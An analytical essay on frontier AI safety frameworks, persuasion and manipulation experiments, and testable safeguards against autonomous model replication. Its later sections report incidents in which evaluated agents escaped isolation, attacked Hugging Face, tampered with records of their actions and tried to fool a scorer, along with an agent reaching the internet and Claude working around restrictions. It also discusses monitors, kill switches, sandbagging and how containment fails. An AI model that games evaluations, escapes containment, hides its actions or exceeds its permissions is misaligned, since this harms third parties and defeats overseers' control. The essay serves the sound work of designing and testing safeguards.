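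In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI would instead handle it through the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse, including influence operations. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for showing where content came from. It also said that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe risks, but did not specify which criterion it failed.

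*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that OpenAI would also stop assessing models for this risk before release. An AI safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI told Fortune the change seemed reasonable. The researcher considered persuasion hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to some people, such as children or those living in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against a trend of companies giving risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be getting closer to posing them.

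thezvi could find only one technical reason for the exclusion, which was OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objected that people might be unable to reverse the effects of persuasion because it had left them unwilling to. A model at the Critical level could presumably also convince people that it was not at that level.

This objection is strong for the Critical level but much weaker for an ordinary advertising campaign, which journalists and opponents can answer. thezvi accepts that society and other teams at OpenAI should deal with much of the lower-level risk. But OpenAI could have kept the higher levels on its list for further research, where it put autonomous replication. By removing persuasion altogether, it gave up its commitment to check whether a model was approaching those levels.

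### Google's threshold and the European rules

Google added its threshold for harmful manipulation to the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in September 2025. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had developed a new set of evaluations for that threshold, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The table compares Google's threshold with OpenAI's two higher levels.

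| Part of the threat | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Open | Open | Anyone who misuses the model |
| Resources | Open | Open | Open |
| Steps | People read or interact with the model's content | The same | People interact with the model |
| Outcome | Open, though OpenAI mentions elections | People act against their natural interest | Beliefs and behaviour change in "identified high stakes contexts", which leads to harm |
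| Level | Like a "country-wide change agent" | "Almost anyone" | "Substantially", with additional harm "at severe scale" |

Google's definition improves on OpenAI's by requiring a change in behaviour as well as belief, and by comparing the harm with a world without generative AI. A tester can also study a particular context, such as investment advice. But Google gives no figure for a substantial change or for severe harm. Its definition is also narrower than OpenAI's. It concerns people who interact with the model, so it doesn't clearly cover a propagandist who uses a model to write posts for others.

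Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, kept the wording and the threshold's "exploratory" label. It raised the recommended security for the model's weights from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups. Google recommended nothing stricter because it expects this harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. The new version also added lower warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google requires a safety case before it releases the model outside the company.

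In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament were worried that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice would make testing for disinformation risks voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires companies to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework covers manipulation again.

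The Code also requires companies to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For manipulation, this could be more useful than a score, because officials can read the conversations and decide whether they agree with the company's judgement. But five samples are far too few to estimate how often a model manipulates people.

### Political persuasion in the laboratory

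Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

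A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and the larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5. Conversations had a larger effect than a 200-word written message (41% larger with GPT-4o). A month after one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

The training that a model received after its basic training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be equally large differed by 3.5 points. Additional training in persuasion also raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models by using a small model trained this way.

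Information about the individual participant added only 0.4 points on average, so a safeguard that only prevented a model from using personal data might do little. But other researchers have found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile are significantly more persuasive. The findings may differ because the studies defined and carried out the tailoring differently.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, enough to move someone from 30 to 56 on the scale. That is a large effect for a short conversation, but it is far from convincing almost anyone to act against their own interests. The experiments measured only what people reported thinking, not actions such as voting or donating. The participants were also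 paid volunteers, and the researchers question how many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI system in ordinary life.

The newest models in these experiments were from the first half of 2025, so the results don't set an upper limit on what models in late 2026 can do.

### From beliefs to behaviour

Google DeepMind's researchers went further by giving participants a chance to act. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictitious investment funds, or chose between two fictitious food supplements.

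About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

Afterwards, participants could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. They could also donate part of a small bonus, invest it, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers told them that the organisations and products were invented.

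The table compares people who read the cards with people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate them. The first row includes only participants who initially leaned the other way. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Result | Public policy: cards / AI | Finance: cards / AI | Health: cards / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 31% / 49% | 35% / 65% | 46% / 55% |
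| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 34% / 40% | 17% / 20%* | 20% / 21%* |
| Gave up or invested bonus money | 12% / 15%* | 52% / 62% | 10% / 11%* |

The odds of changing sides were 3.4 times as high with the AI as with the cards in finance, 2.1 times as high in public policy and 1.4 times as high in health. The effect on behaviour was smaller and less consistent, so a test that measured only beliefs would have made the model look more effective than one that also asked people to spend money.

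Even the changes in behaviour fall short of the harm that Google fears. The bonuses were worth only a few dollars. In the finance study, participants invested in their final mix of funds, so the 62% includes people who ignored the model's advice. Someone who moved from the risky fund to the stable one counted as having changed sides, though that may have been a sensible decision.

The gap is partly deliberate. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they treat small changes as a sign of what might happen when more is at stake. This is a reasonable compromise, but someone still has to decide how much a $1 investment can tell us about a lost pension. People may be easier to influence when little is at stake, or they may be more vulnerable when they are frightened about their savings.

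Results also varied by country, and India differed most clearly from the other two. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the health and policy studies, but the conversations and cards strengthened their existing beliefs less often. A company that tests a safeguard only in the United States would therefore have weak evidence about how it works in India.

Both research teams tested the models' ability to influence people but did not test the safeguards. King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind separately tests safeguards on its models' outputs. A developer could still use the experiments' measures to test a safeguard, by applying them to a model before and after adding the safeguard.

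### Three safeguards that a company could test

A company can protect people against some of what makes persuasion dangerous, even without a definition of superhuman persuasion. The pass levels in this table are invented.

| Safeguard | Measure | Failure event | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit manipulative techniques | Share of replies that contain a listed technique when a customer tells the model to win people over | The upper bound on this share exceeds 1% | The model withholds honest but frightening warnings |
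| Detect coordinated accounts | Number of posts that a planted network produces before staff close it | Any planted network produces more than 1,000 posts | Legitimate groups lose access |
| Protect people who make financial decisions | Additional share of people who choose a clearly worse fund after using the assistant | The upper bound on this share exceeds 5 percentage points | Customers delay or abandon good decisions |

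**Limiting manipulative techniques.** Google DeepMind's researchers worked with outside experts to list eight manipulative techniques, including false promises, false urgency, appeals to guilt, and appeals to fear that exaggerate a danger. In the policy study, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one of these techniques when the researchers told the model to use them. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did.

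To support a limit of 1%, testers would need about 300 replies without a single listed technique, each from a different conversation.

They also need a reliable way to recognise the techniques. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI model as the judge. On clear examples, it found 94% of the manipulative replies, and 93% of the replies it flagged were manipulative. Together with its overall accuracy of 95%, these figures imply that it flagged about 4.6% of the clean replies. If 1,000 out of 100,000 replies in real use were manipulative, then at these rates the judge would catch about 940 of them but also flag about 4,500 clean ones, so only one flag in six would be correct.

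The AI judge agreed with human raters much less often on difficult examples, only 57% of the time, and the humans had trouble agreeing among themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, experts scored 0.15 with the AI judge and slightly below zero with other people. The researchers suggest that the AI judge has learned a more stable definition than ordinary raters use. But 0.15 is close to chance, and the experts looked at only a few examples. A safeguard claim should therefore specify who judges the replies and what happens when the judges disagree.

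Even a perfect limit on these techniques might not make the model much less persuasive. In the policy study, the model used them in 71% fewer replies when it wasn't instructed to manipulate, but 46% of people still changed sides, compared with 49% when it was. That difference was not statistically significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less persuasion. The safeguard would still protect people from being deceived or pressured, which the researchers define as a harm in itself, but the company couldn't claim that it prevents changes of opinion.

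**Detecting coordinated accounts.** A company can look for organisations that run groups of accounts while pretending the accounts belong to unrelated people. It doesn't have to know whether the posts would persuade anyone, because the deception lies in the false identities. OpenAI lists detecting influence operations among the measures that replaced its persuasion threshold.

The company could test its monitoring with seeded events. Outside testers would create 30 networks of 20 accounts each and use them to write political posts without publishing them. Staff who didn't know about the test would have to close each network before it had produced 1,000 posts. If they closed all 30 in time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for networks like these would be about 10%.

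False alarms would affect whole groups. Volunteers on the same campaign, pupils in the same class or staff at the same translation agency may send similar requests at similar times. If the company had 5,000 such groups of 20 people and wrongly closed 1% of them, 1,000 legitimate customers would lose access. It could reduce the number of wrongful closures by asking a group to explain itself before closing its accounts, but a real propagandist would then have more time to write posts.

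The company sees only its own accounts, so it would miss a group that used a downloadable model. The social media platform where the posts appear would have to look for that group.

A company that wants to protect people making financial decisions can define a bad outcome without defining manipulation. Suppose two funds hold the same shares, but one charges two percentage points more per year. Almost any investor is better off with the cheaper one. A broker secretly instructs an AI assistant to promote the expensive fund. The safeguard requires the assistant to reveal who is paying for the recommendation and to show both fees before anyone can buy.

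The company could randomly assign 1,000 people to the safeguarded assistant and 1,000 to a neutral fact sheet. Suppose 21% of the first group and 20% of the second choose the expensive fund. The 95% upper bound on the difference is about four percentage points, so the safeguard passes. With only 200 people in each group, the same percentages would give an upper bound of nearly eight points and the safeguard would fail, so the company can't pass by running a trial too small to detect a problem. As in Google DeepMind's studies, the participants would use imaginary funds and learn the truth afterwards.

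The company should run a second trial in which the assistant recommends the cheaper fund. If the warnings make people suspicious of this advice too, some will choose the expensive fund or give up. The company can count these people to measure the harm done by false alarms. A company that ran only the first trial might keep adding warnings without noticing that it was driving customers away from good advice.

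This test works because one fund is plainly worse. A similar test would be much harder to design for a choice between a risky fund and a safe one, and even harder for a referendum. Passing this test would also provide no evidence about whether the assistant could talk someone into a bad loan.

### Can true argument be separated from manipulation?

If testers count every change of mind as harm, a model that corrects a false belief fails the test. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI's 2023 scale would have counted this result as evidence of a dangerous ability, because it measured how persuasive a model was, not whether its arguments were true.

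King distinguishes persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits their weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Each definition combines a method with a result, so some cases fit neither. For example, an exaggerated warning might persuade a smoker to quit, or accurate facts might lead an investor to a fund that later collapses. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulation only by its method. They say a model manipulates people if it deliberately gets around their ability to reason, whether or not the result is bad for them.

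Their definition suits tests of a model's replies, but a model can also mislead people with factual claims. In the British experiments, models were most persuasive when researchers told them to provide a lot of information, and each additional factual claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Rational persuasion is supposed to use information, but about 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

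The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to remove many false claims without making its model much less convincing. That would ease worries about deception, but not the fear that one company or government could use even accurate arguments to move millions of people in the direction it chooses.

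False claims are also easier to detect than true statements that mislead, such as a description of only a fund's good years. In the British study, an AI fact-checker's ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84, where 1 is perfect). Google DeepMind's experiments don't isolate the effect of misleading people with true statements, because both the conversations and the information cards were one-sided.

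Testers could measure how much of a model's persuasion depends on false or missing information by giving people the correct and missing information afterwards. One group would talk to the model and report its opinion, then read corrections of any false claims and the best arguments on the other side, and report its opinion again. A second group would read a balanced account from the start. Suppose 40% of the first group change sides after the conversation but only 25% still hold the new opinion after the corrections, while 22% of the second group change sides. False or missing information would then account for about 15 of the 40 percentage points. The remaining three-point gap between the groups might come from the model's tone, people's reluctance to change their minds twice, or chance.

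The balanced account is easy to write when it compares two funds with different fees. In a dispute over taxes or immigration, each side may call the account biased, so the company would need people from both sides to agree on it before the trial. Testers can therefore probably separate argument from manipulation in finance and some areas of health well before they can in politics, where OpenAI placed the greatest danger in its High level.

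Even the easy cases would be doubtful with a model near the Critical level, because it might have persuaded the people who write the account or judge the replies. A company could reduce this risk by choosing writers and judges who have never used the model and having them check each claim separately instead of reading the model's whole argument. The company would have to choose these people before release, since it might struggle to find any once the model was widely used.

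## What would a testable safeguard against autonomous replication look like?

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it kept autonomous replication on a list for further research. Neither threat was well defined, but replication is much easier to turn into testable claims. To copy itself and keep running, an AI system needs computers, money and a network connection. Testers can observe all of these, even if they disagree about the system's goals or how much harm its copies would cause.

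### What counts as a copy

Taken together, METR's and OpenAI's descriptions of the threat cover a model that obtains resources, copies itself, keeps running and resists attempts to stop it. Neither specifies how many copies there must be or how long they must survive.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a narrower definition in the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. A model replicates itself if it deploys "a complete, functional replica" onto other machines without human supervision, so a second copy on the same computer doesn't count. A tester can check whether the replica is complete by comparing its files with the original's, and whether it is functional by sending it some requests. "Without human supervision" is harder to apply, because a person might tell the model to copy itself and then leave it alone. The tester has to decide beforehand whether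 that counts.

The 2026 edition also adds a scenario in which resources are limited and the model faces a persistent threat of termination. A model might copy itself when asked but not to avoid being shut down, or the reverse, so a test of one behavior is weak evidence about the other. The lab chose 13 models for the whole edition and ended its evaluation period on 31 January 2026. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so the definition and the scenario are now more useful than the scores.

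A model might also copy itself within the company that built it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of "rogue deployments", which are AI models running on an AI company's own computers without permission. These copies wouldn't need a bank account or a rented server, so a developer has to treat internal copying as a separate pathway that only its own safeguards can block.

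### A safeguard for every step

Like RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of replication tests, the table divides the threat into steps. It gives one safeguard for each step. OpenAI published the 35-second figure, but the other pass levels are invented.

| Step | What the model needs | Safeguard and owner | Measure | Pass level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the outside world | A network connection | Keep research computers off the internet (developer) | Messages that arrive at a test server outside | None, after red teams have spent $1 million |
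| Copy its weights | A large outgoing transfer | Limit the total speed of outgoing data (developer) | Fastest speed at which testers can send out random data | At most 1 megabyte per second |
| Get money | An account that can receive it | Check who is opening the account (bank) | Share of applications from invented people that the bank accepts | Upper bound of 1% |
| Rent computers | A customer account with access to AI chips | Check who is renting enough chips to run a copy (cloud provider) | Share of invented customers that the provider accepts | Upper bound of 1% |
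| Keep running | Chips and electricity, week after week | Find and close unauthorised copies (cloud provider) | Share of planted stand-ins closed within a week | Lower bound above 20% |
| Resist shutdown | Continued output after a command to stop | Stop all output from one central system (developer) | Time from the command to the last output | At most 35 seconds in each of 60 drills |

People will agree on whether most of these failures happened. They can check whether a message arrived at the test server, whereas two specialists may read the same political conversation and disagree about whether the model manipulated anyone. The bank and the cloud provider would each need to handle 300 test applications without a mistake to support an upper bound of 1% on its error rate.

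The pass level for copying the weights can be calculated from their size and how quickly staff find and stop unauthorised transfers. If the weights take up one terabyte and outgoing data is limited to one megabyte per second, the transfer takes about 11.6 days. If staff stop it within a day, less than 9% of the file gets out, which is unlikely to be enough to run the model. The limit has to apply to all connections together, because a model with ten separately limited connections could send the whole file in about 28 hours. Testers can check this by sending random data over as many connections as they can open.

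A developer may not need the speed limit in a training environment with no outside connection. The limit matters for a model that serves customers, because that model has to send out its answers.

The figure of 20% for closing copies depends on how fast they multiply. Suppose a copy earns $1,000 a week more than it costs to run, and launching another costs $4,000. Four copies can then pay for one new copy each week, so their number grows by a quarter. If cloud providers close a share *c* of all copies at the end of each week, the number changes by a factor of:

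1.25 × (1 − *c*)

The copies die out only if this is below 1, which requires *c* to be more than 20%. If each copy launches *b* others per week, the general condition is *c* > *b* / (1 + *b*). Copies that doubled every week would die out only if providers closed more than half of them each week. A developer can estimate *b* by testing how well its model earns money, and the pass level has to rise as models get better at earning it.

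To measure *c*, testers can plant harmless programs that use chips and networks as a copied model would. If providers shut down 30 out of 100 within a week, the 95% lower bound on *c* is about 22%, and the safeguard passes. But an average can be misleading, because copies may be running on computers that nobody checks. Ten such copies, growing by a quarter a week, would become about 870 after 20 weeks, however well the providers do elsewhere. Testers therefore have to plant some of the programs in places that are hard to search.

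Checks on customers may stop a copy that uses a made-up identity, but not one that works with a willing human who shows a real passport. Copies might also use hijacked computers. As in an attack tree, better checks then raise a copy's costs only by the difference between renting computers and the next cheapest option.

No single company can make the whole claim. A developer can't order a bank to run tests, and a bank has little reason to look for AI systems among its customers when ordinary fraudsters cost it more. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer's safeguards on the first two steps achieve nothing, and protection depends entirely on the banks and cloud providers.

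### Safeguards that failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal cybersecurity evaluation in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The AI agents being tested escaped and breached Hugging Face's systems. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 that had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

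The agents were looking for information about how the evaluation scored them, not trying to replicate. But they had obtained the network connection that a copy would need, and OpenAI didn't notice for about a week. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

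OpenAI had relied on both isolation and monitoring. The isolation failed, and the monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI had concentrated it on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The company later accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The agents had also tampered with records of their own actions, which might have misled an auditor who relied on them.

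OpenAI then paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and resumed it in stages. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident.

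Two months later, another safeguard failed. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

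Detection time had fallen from about a week to 12 minutes, so a company that tested only its detection would have recorded a success. Deliberately setting off the alarm in a drill might have revealed the fault in the automatic stop before an agent did. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, added blocks in two independent layers, and decided not to resume training that particular model.

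Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data or on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

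Many of these restrictions belonged to somebody else. A website's owner may have built one to deter casual human visitors, without expecting an AI agent that keeps trying. A developer that counts on banks or cloud providers to stop a replicating model is similarly assuming that safeguards it doesn't control will work, so it should ask for test results before it includes those safeguards in a claim.

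*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Testers can easily check that safeguard, but an evaluation on an imitation of the web may be less realistic and easier for a model to recognise as a test.

### What can be tested without knowing the model's motives

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model might replicate as a way to complete a task, rather than from the desire to survive that people often imagine. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and 80,000 Hours attributes the risk of rogue deployments to training that rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. A model trained this way might take extra computing power to finish its work.

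Even after an incident, motives can be hard to establish. Many media reports described the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to find the answers to the evaluation, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to fool the scoring program. Three of their researchers had spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and their analysis ran to 91 pages. A test of whether agents could reach the internet would have had the same result under either explanation.

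On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of how it protects models at each stage from training to release. The company combines four kinds of safeguard: alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. For models still in research, OpenAI says it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed summary in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

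Testers can check several of the research safeguards by observing what happens, which fits the constraint-based analysis engineers use when they can't describe an attacker.

OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access, behind three barriers. One restricts what each model may do, another separates its work from the underlying computer, and the last separates the whole cluster from the internet. A tester can put a server outside the cluster and check whether anything inside reaches it. Since August, OpenAI has also aimed to design its network controls so that compromising any single component wouldn't give a model internet access. The company can test this by giving a red team control of one component at a time and checking whether it can reach the outside server.

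**Automatic halts.** If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system should automatically alert security staff and stop the workload. Testers can make a harmless connection from inside the environment and check that the alert and the halt both occur. They should repeat the test for every type of workload, because a halt that works for evaluations may not work for training.

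One testable property of a safeguard is how quickly it can stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Testers can give the stop command at random times, including when the system is busiest, and record when the last output appears. Output should also stop if Control Room fails, which testers can check by switching it off for part of the cluster.

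The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the model. In September, about 2 hours and 42 minutes passed between the agent's first successful question and the end of the run. If monitoring again takes 12 minutes to raise an alert, and staff then use the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows them to rule out a false alarm, output ends after about 43 minutes. If software instead gives the stop command as soon as the alert is raised, output ends after less than 13 minutes.

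These differences matter more when many agents work at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If each agent takes one action every ten seconds, together they take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds, about 755,000 in the 13-minute case, and 9.7 million in the time the September incident lasted. A claim about stopping a replicating model should therefore set a limit for the whole period from the first forbidden action to the last output.

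Stopping a model's output also doesn't end a program that the model has already started on another computer. And Control Room doesn't cover everything OpenAI runs, because it was built for research. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order directing state officials to work towards a regularly tested "kill switch" for the most advanced models. But Stan reports that experts doubt a switch is enough, partly because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them.

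Testing becomes harder once employees start using a model in their daily work. The model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages and source code, so the company can no longer claim that the model is isolated. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring, and watches particularly for signs that a model is sending out confidential data. Testers can still check the monitoring by staging events, such as sending a harmless marked file to an unauthorised address.

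Alignment tests measure how a model behaves in situations that the testers chose. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave. To conclude that the model would also behave well when it had a chance to copy itself, testers have to assume something about why it behaved well in the test. That assumption may be wrong if the model recognised that it was being tested.

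### When the red team is weaker than the model

Passing an isolation test shows that a boundary withstood a particular attacker. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models for red-teaming. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, these agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The company strengthened its defences before it resumed frontier training.

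The results are good evidence that the red team was capable. They also show that a boundary's reputation is weak evidence of its security, because the agents defeated some defences that engineers had already hardened. Before the exercise, a claim that these defences were secure might have seemed convincing if it was based on the opinion of security experts.

As training makes a new model more capable, it may become able to escape a boundary that held against last month's strongest model. A developer who claims that a safeguard works should therefore state which model served as the red team, and the claim should expire when the new model overtakes it. The developer can then pause training, have a recent version of the new model attack the boundary, and continue only if the boundary holds. This reduces the capability gap between the red team and the model in training but doesn't close it, because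 the version used as the red team is always a little older than the next one training produces.

Axios reported in September that AI companies could no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Companies therefore have reason to combine isolation with monitoring and a way to stop agents quickly, and to test each safeguard as if the others had failed. For example, testers can deliberately open a path to the internet and measure how long the company takes to notice and stop a harmless agent that uses it.

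### Does replication harm anyone?

Critics can object that replication by itself harms nobody. A copy that rents a computer and pays its bills honestly may do very little harm. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and many were only a nuisance. If copies went on to commit fraud or attack a hospital, developers could guard against those harms directly. The objection also has some support in METR's and OpenAI's descriptions of the threat, which don't specify how people would be harmed.

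The usual reply is that developers can no longer correct a model once it has replicated. After the September incident, OpenAI could end the run, study what had happened and abandon the model, because the model was running on OpenAI's computers. If a working copy had been running elsewhere, none of this would have affected it. The copy would also have escaped the company's filters, account bans and monitoring, which operate outside the model. Replication would make other threats worse, because a developer that discovered a dangerous ability or tendency in the model could no longer restrict access to the copy.

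This reply is convincing for a highly capable model whose copies nobody can find. It is weaker if a cloud provider shuts down the only copy the next morning, because people have regained control. It is also weaker if anyone can already download the model, because its developer had given up most of its control before any copy ran on its own. The danger depends on what the model can do, which testers can measure before release, and on how many copies there are and how long they survive, for which the growth calculation gives a rough idea.

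A developer doesn't have to settle this argument to test whether a model can leave its systems, but the argument affects how much the developer should do to prevent that. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and its pauses delayed research by weeks. A company with a less capable model could reasonably choose less demanding safeguards, provided that it states how capable the model may become before the company has to add the more demanding ones.

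## What should a developer do about a threat it cannot yet measure?

Testers can observe whether a model leaves its developer's computers, but they have no comparable event to watch for with superhuman persuasion. A developer still has to decide how to treat such a threat. It could leave the threat out of its binding rules, make a new case for each model, adopt temporary safeguards, or stop development until it knows which safeguards it needs.

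### Binding rules only for measurable threats

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets binding thresholds only for Tracked Categories, which are risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk that meets every criterion except measurability therefore has no binding threshold, even if it could do more damage than a tracked risk. OpenAI can make such a risk a Research Category. It then works on the threat model and on ways to measure the risk, and shares summaries of its findings where feasible. The framework has five Research Categories.

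| Research Category | What worries OpenAI | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | A model carries out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model at High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | A model performs differently in safety tests than in real use | Find test methods that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
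| Autonomous replication and adaptation | A model survives, copies itself and gathers resources, causing severe harm | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | A model deceives its overseers or sabotages its safeguards | Require the case for the safeguards to hold up despite this, for any model at High or Critical |
| Nuclear and radiological | A model helps someone create such a threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

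Some of these responses already affect what OpenAI must do before it releases a dangerous model. But for replication, the only response is to promote the category, and OpenAI has set no date for deciding whether to do so. The category covers only replication that doesn't rely on abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere, which makes the gap somewhat smaller. For example, a model that broke into servers to copy itself would also raise the cybersecurity risk, which has binding thresholds.

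The best argument for this approach is that an untestable rule might make the public believe it is protected when it isn't. If a framework banned the release of any "superhumanly persuasive" model, every model would pass, because no test could show that one had failed. A short list also lets a company concentrate its testers on the worst dangers, which is OpenAI's stated reason for setting a high bar for severity.

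thezvi, the pen name of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, especially against autonomous models. OpenAI's 2023 framework had treated unknown unknowns as a threat category of their own. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI revises the framework once such a threat becomes known. For thezvi, this defeats the purpose of preparing, since a company should be tracking risks long before they become problems.

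A company can prepare for surprises by, for instance, monitoring all its models and keeping the ability to stop them quickly. It can do this even if, as OpenAI could reply, nobody can write a capability threshold for an unknown threat. The Hugging Face breach shows why such preparation matters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI left the model unmonitored because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The breach only partly supports thezvi's objection, though, because OpenAI had already listed cybersecurity as a Tracked Category.

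### An argument instead of fixed levels

Anthropic used to specify safeguards well in advance. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of model ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic could not put the next set in place in time, it would pause. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped this approach for future levels. Version 3.4 was in force at the start of December (Anthropic, 2026).

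In that version, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, much like a safety case. One threshold concerns AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and might sabotage the work around them. The developer would have to argue that its systems won't carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. At first, it might only need to show that they aren't capable of such sabotage. As that became harder to show, the argument would also have to cover monitoring, limits on the systems' access, and evidence about how they tend to behave.

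Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Its own, more modest plan includes keeping its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

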